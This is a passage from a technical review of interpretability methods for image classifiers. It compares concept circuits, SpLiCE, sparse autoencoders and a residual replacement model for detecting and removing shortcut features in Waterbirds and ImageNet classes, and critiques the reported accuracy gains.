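How well heat maps reveal shortcuts may depend on what they map. Grad-CAM helped people find both of the shortcuts that Chen and colleagues' circuits rediscovered, but in Adebayo and colleagues' dog-breed experiment, maps of the whole class score didn't help people detect a fault. Neuhaus and colleagues mapped one contribution at a time and showed each map next to pictures that shared the cue, which made the question much easier to answer. An earlier ImageNet search used heat maps of single neurons and missed the graffiti and the feeder.

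Neuhaus and colleagues also checked their findings without relying on any explanation. They collected photographs of bird feeders without hummingbirds, and four networks labelled them "hummingbird". Some of the pictures contained bees, which have their own ImageNet class. Anyone using a circuit to look for shortcuts could do the same check.

### Removing the background from Waterbirds

Chen and colleagues also used their circuits to repair a classifier. They chose Waterbirds, whose creators pasted cut-out birds onto photographs of land and water. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, according to *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (2021). The classifier was a linear probe, which is a weighted sum trained on CLIP's final image vector. The repair has three steps:

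1. Find one circuit for training pictures with water backgrounds and another for those with land backgrounds.
2. Keep the features that appear in both circuits, since these should represent the birds.
3. Set the features that appear in only one of them to their average values.

| Method | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| SpLiCE | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.99 | 0.53 |
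| Another sparse autoencoder (BatchTopK) | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| Random active features | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Concept circuits | 0.95 | 0.71 |

Accuracy rose by 23 points for waterbirds on land and fell by three for landbirds on land. The random features are a better comparison here than in the ImageNet test because Chen and colleagues chose them from highly active features. Removing these random features made the shortcut worse, so the circuits clearly selected features that mattered.

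The method removes features by comparing two lists, so a person could run it without understanding the circuits or looking at any pictures or labels. The result is evidence that concept circuits let people control a classifier, but it doesn't test whether the circuits help people understand it.

The repair required someone to suspect that the background was a shortcut and sort the training pictures by background. The two lists could also differ for reasons other than the background. If most of the pictures on water show waterbirds, a feature for webbed feet might appear only in the water circuit, and the method would remove it along with features for waves.

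The size of the improvement is hard to judge because the table covers only pictures on land. A probe that labeled more birds as waterbirds would also do better on waterbirds and worse on landbirds. Suppose the probe's scores for the two kinds of bird follow bell curves of equal width. Lowering the original probe's threshold until its accuracy on landbirds fell to 0.95 would raise its accuracy on waterbirds from 0.48 to about 0.64, without removing any features. The same adjustment would raise the sparse autoencoder's accuracy on waterbirds from 0.53 to about 0.78, or at least 0.73 allowing for rounding, which is higher than the 0.71 for concept circuits.

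This is a rough estimate, and real scores may not follow bell curves. But it suggests that much of the advantage could come from a different balance between the two answers. Results for birds on water would help settle this, because a probe biased towards "waterbird" would misclassify more landbirds there.

SpLiCE, the strongest competitor in the table, comes from *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024). It rewrites CLIP's final image vector as a sum of a few word vectors, so every feature has a name from the start. In the training set, the word with the most weight for landbirds was "bamboo", at 0.0196, compared with 0.0007 for waterbirds. In the balanced test set, its weight was 0.010 for landbirds and 0.008 for waterbirds. A person can identify the shortcut from these weights. The researchers then removed "bamboo", "forest", "hiking", "rainforest" and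 two-word phrases containing "forest" by hand.

The first two rows of Chen and colleagues' table are identical to SpLiCE's published results, so they may have copied these rows instead of rerunning the method. If so, small differences in the setup could affect the comparison.

The table also omits repairs based on saliency maps. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) trains a classifier so that its heat maps stay inside a box around the bird. Using boxes for only 1% of the training pictures improved accuracy overall and on waterbirds on land, which the training set did not contain. However, in the 2021 Waterbirds experiments mentioned above, the network whose heat maps matched the birds best had the worst accuracy when the backgrounds were swapped. Repairs based on circuits and on heat maps would need to be compared on the same network to establish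 whether circuits work better.

Simpler internal methods have produced similar gains without needing a circuit. Gandelsman and colleagues removed whole attention heads from CLIP. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) set ten components associated with location, but not with birds, to their average values, which improved performance on the worst group in every model tested. The gains aren't directly comparable because these studies used different classifiers.

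Methods that focus on accuracy do much better. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) lists worst-group accuracies of 91.6% and 92.3% for two established methods that use background labels. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports over 90% without any examples of the rare combinations. These methods involve further training, unlike the circuit repair, but a developer who only wanted a better bird classifier would probably choose one of them.

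### Features that people labelled

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* relies much more on human judgement. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of three transformers and labelled 200 features in each layer by hand, about 6,600 in total. They sorted the features into categories such as lines, colours, textures and objects, and checked each other's interpretations. The researchers and 16 students with no background in this research also rated whether features and ordinary neurons were interpretable, without knowing which was which. Both groups found the features easier to interpret than the neurons in every layer, although the middle layers were harder than the early and late ones.

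The residual replacement model links these features into a circuit for one picture. It starts with the k features in the last layer that matter most for the class, then works backwards, each time choosing the k features with the strongest links to those already selected:

I(u→d) = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u′)

Here m is the class score minus the average score of all classes, and u′ is the median activation of feature u. The formula estimates how much u affects the class through d alone. Choosing features by these links instead of by their total importance should produce a connected circuit.

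In the circuit for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the early layers contain features for the colour green. Features for round shapes appear by layer 6, for round fruits by layer 8, and for Granny Smiths specifically in layer 9. Another circuit combines colour contrasts into lines and lines into a curve detector, much as in InceptionV1. This suggests the hand-traced curve circuit wasn't unique to one convolutional network.

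The researchers also tested the links between features. They removed the circuit's features in one layer and measured how much its features in later layers weakened on average, a score they call causality. The table shows the causality and faithfulness of the supervised ViT's circuits.

| Circuit | Faithfulness (%) | Causality (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2 | 35.6 |
| Method by Rajaram and colleagues, reimplemented | 56.3 | 57.2 |
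| Residual replacement model | 94.1 | 54.5 |

The new method is far ahead on faithfulness but slightly behind on causality, so reproducing the class score is evidently a separate achievement from identifying the right links. The 94.1% is an average over circuits of many sizes, up to the whole network. The circuits that the researchers use to explain pictures have only three features per layer, and we can't tell from the average how faithful those are.

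They then looked for shortcuts in seven ImageNet classes. For each class, they read the circuit for a single picture, identified the feature that represented the shortcut and removed it. For "freight car", the final feature drew on graffiti, containers and wheels, and they removed the graffiti. They measured the result by the chance that the classifier gives a real picture of the class a higher probability than a picture with only the shortcut. SpuFix, the repair by Neuhaus and colleagues, subtracts the shortcut's contribution α from the class score whenever α is positive.

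| | ImageNet accuracy | Real picture ranked above shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.849 | 0.854 |
| One feature removed per class | 0.848 | 0.904 |
| SpuFix | 0.848 | 0.917 |

Removing one feature per class achieved about four fifths of SpuFix's improvement with almost no loss of accuracy, although SpuFix analyses all the training pictures of a class. The published comparison doesn't include removing a different feature from the same circuits, so some of the improvement might not depend on which feature is removed.

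This repair is better evidence of understanding than the one on Waterbirds, because it worked only if a person had read the labels correctly. "Bird feeder" and "tennis court" were predictions about what removing a feature would do, and on average they were right. But the researchers already knew which seven shortcuts to look for, and they had built the method and labelled thousands of its features. A developer with an unfamiliar classifier would have neither advantage, and would first have to notice that a feature in the circuit didn't belong there.
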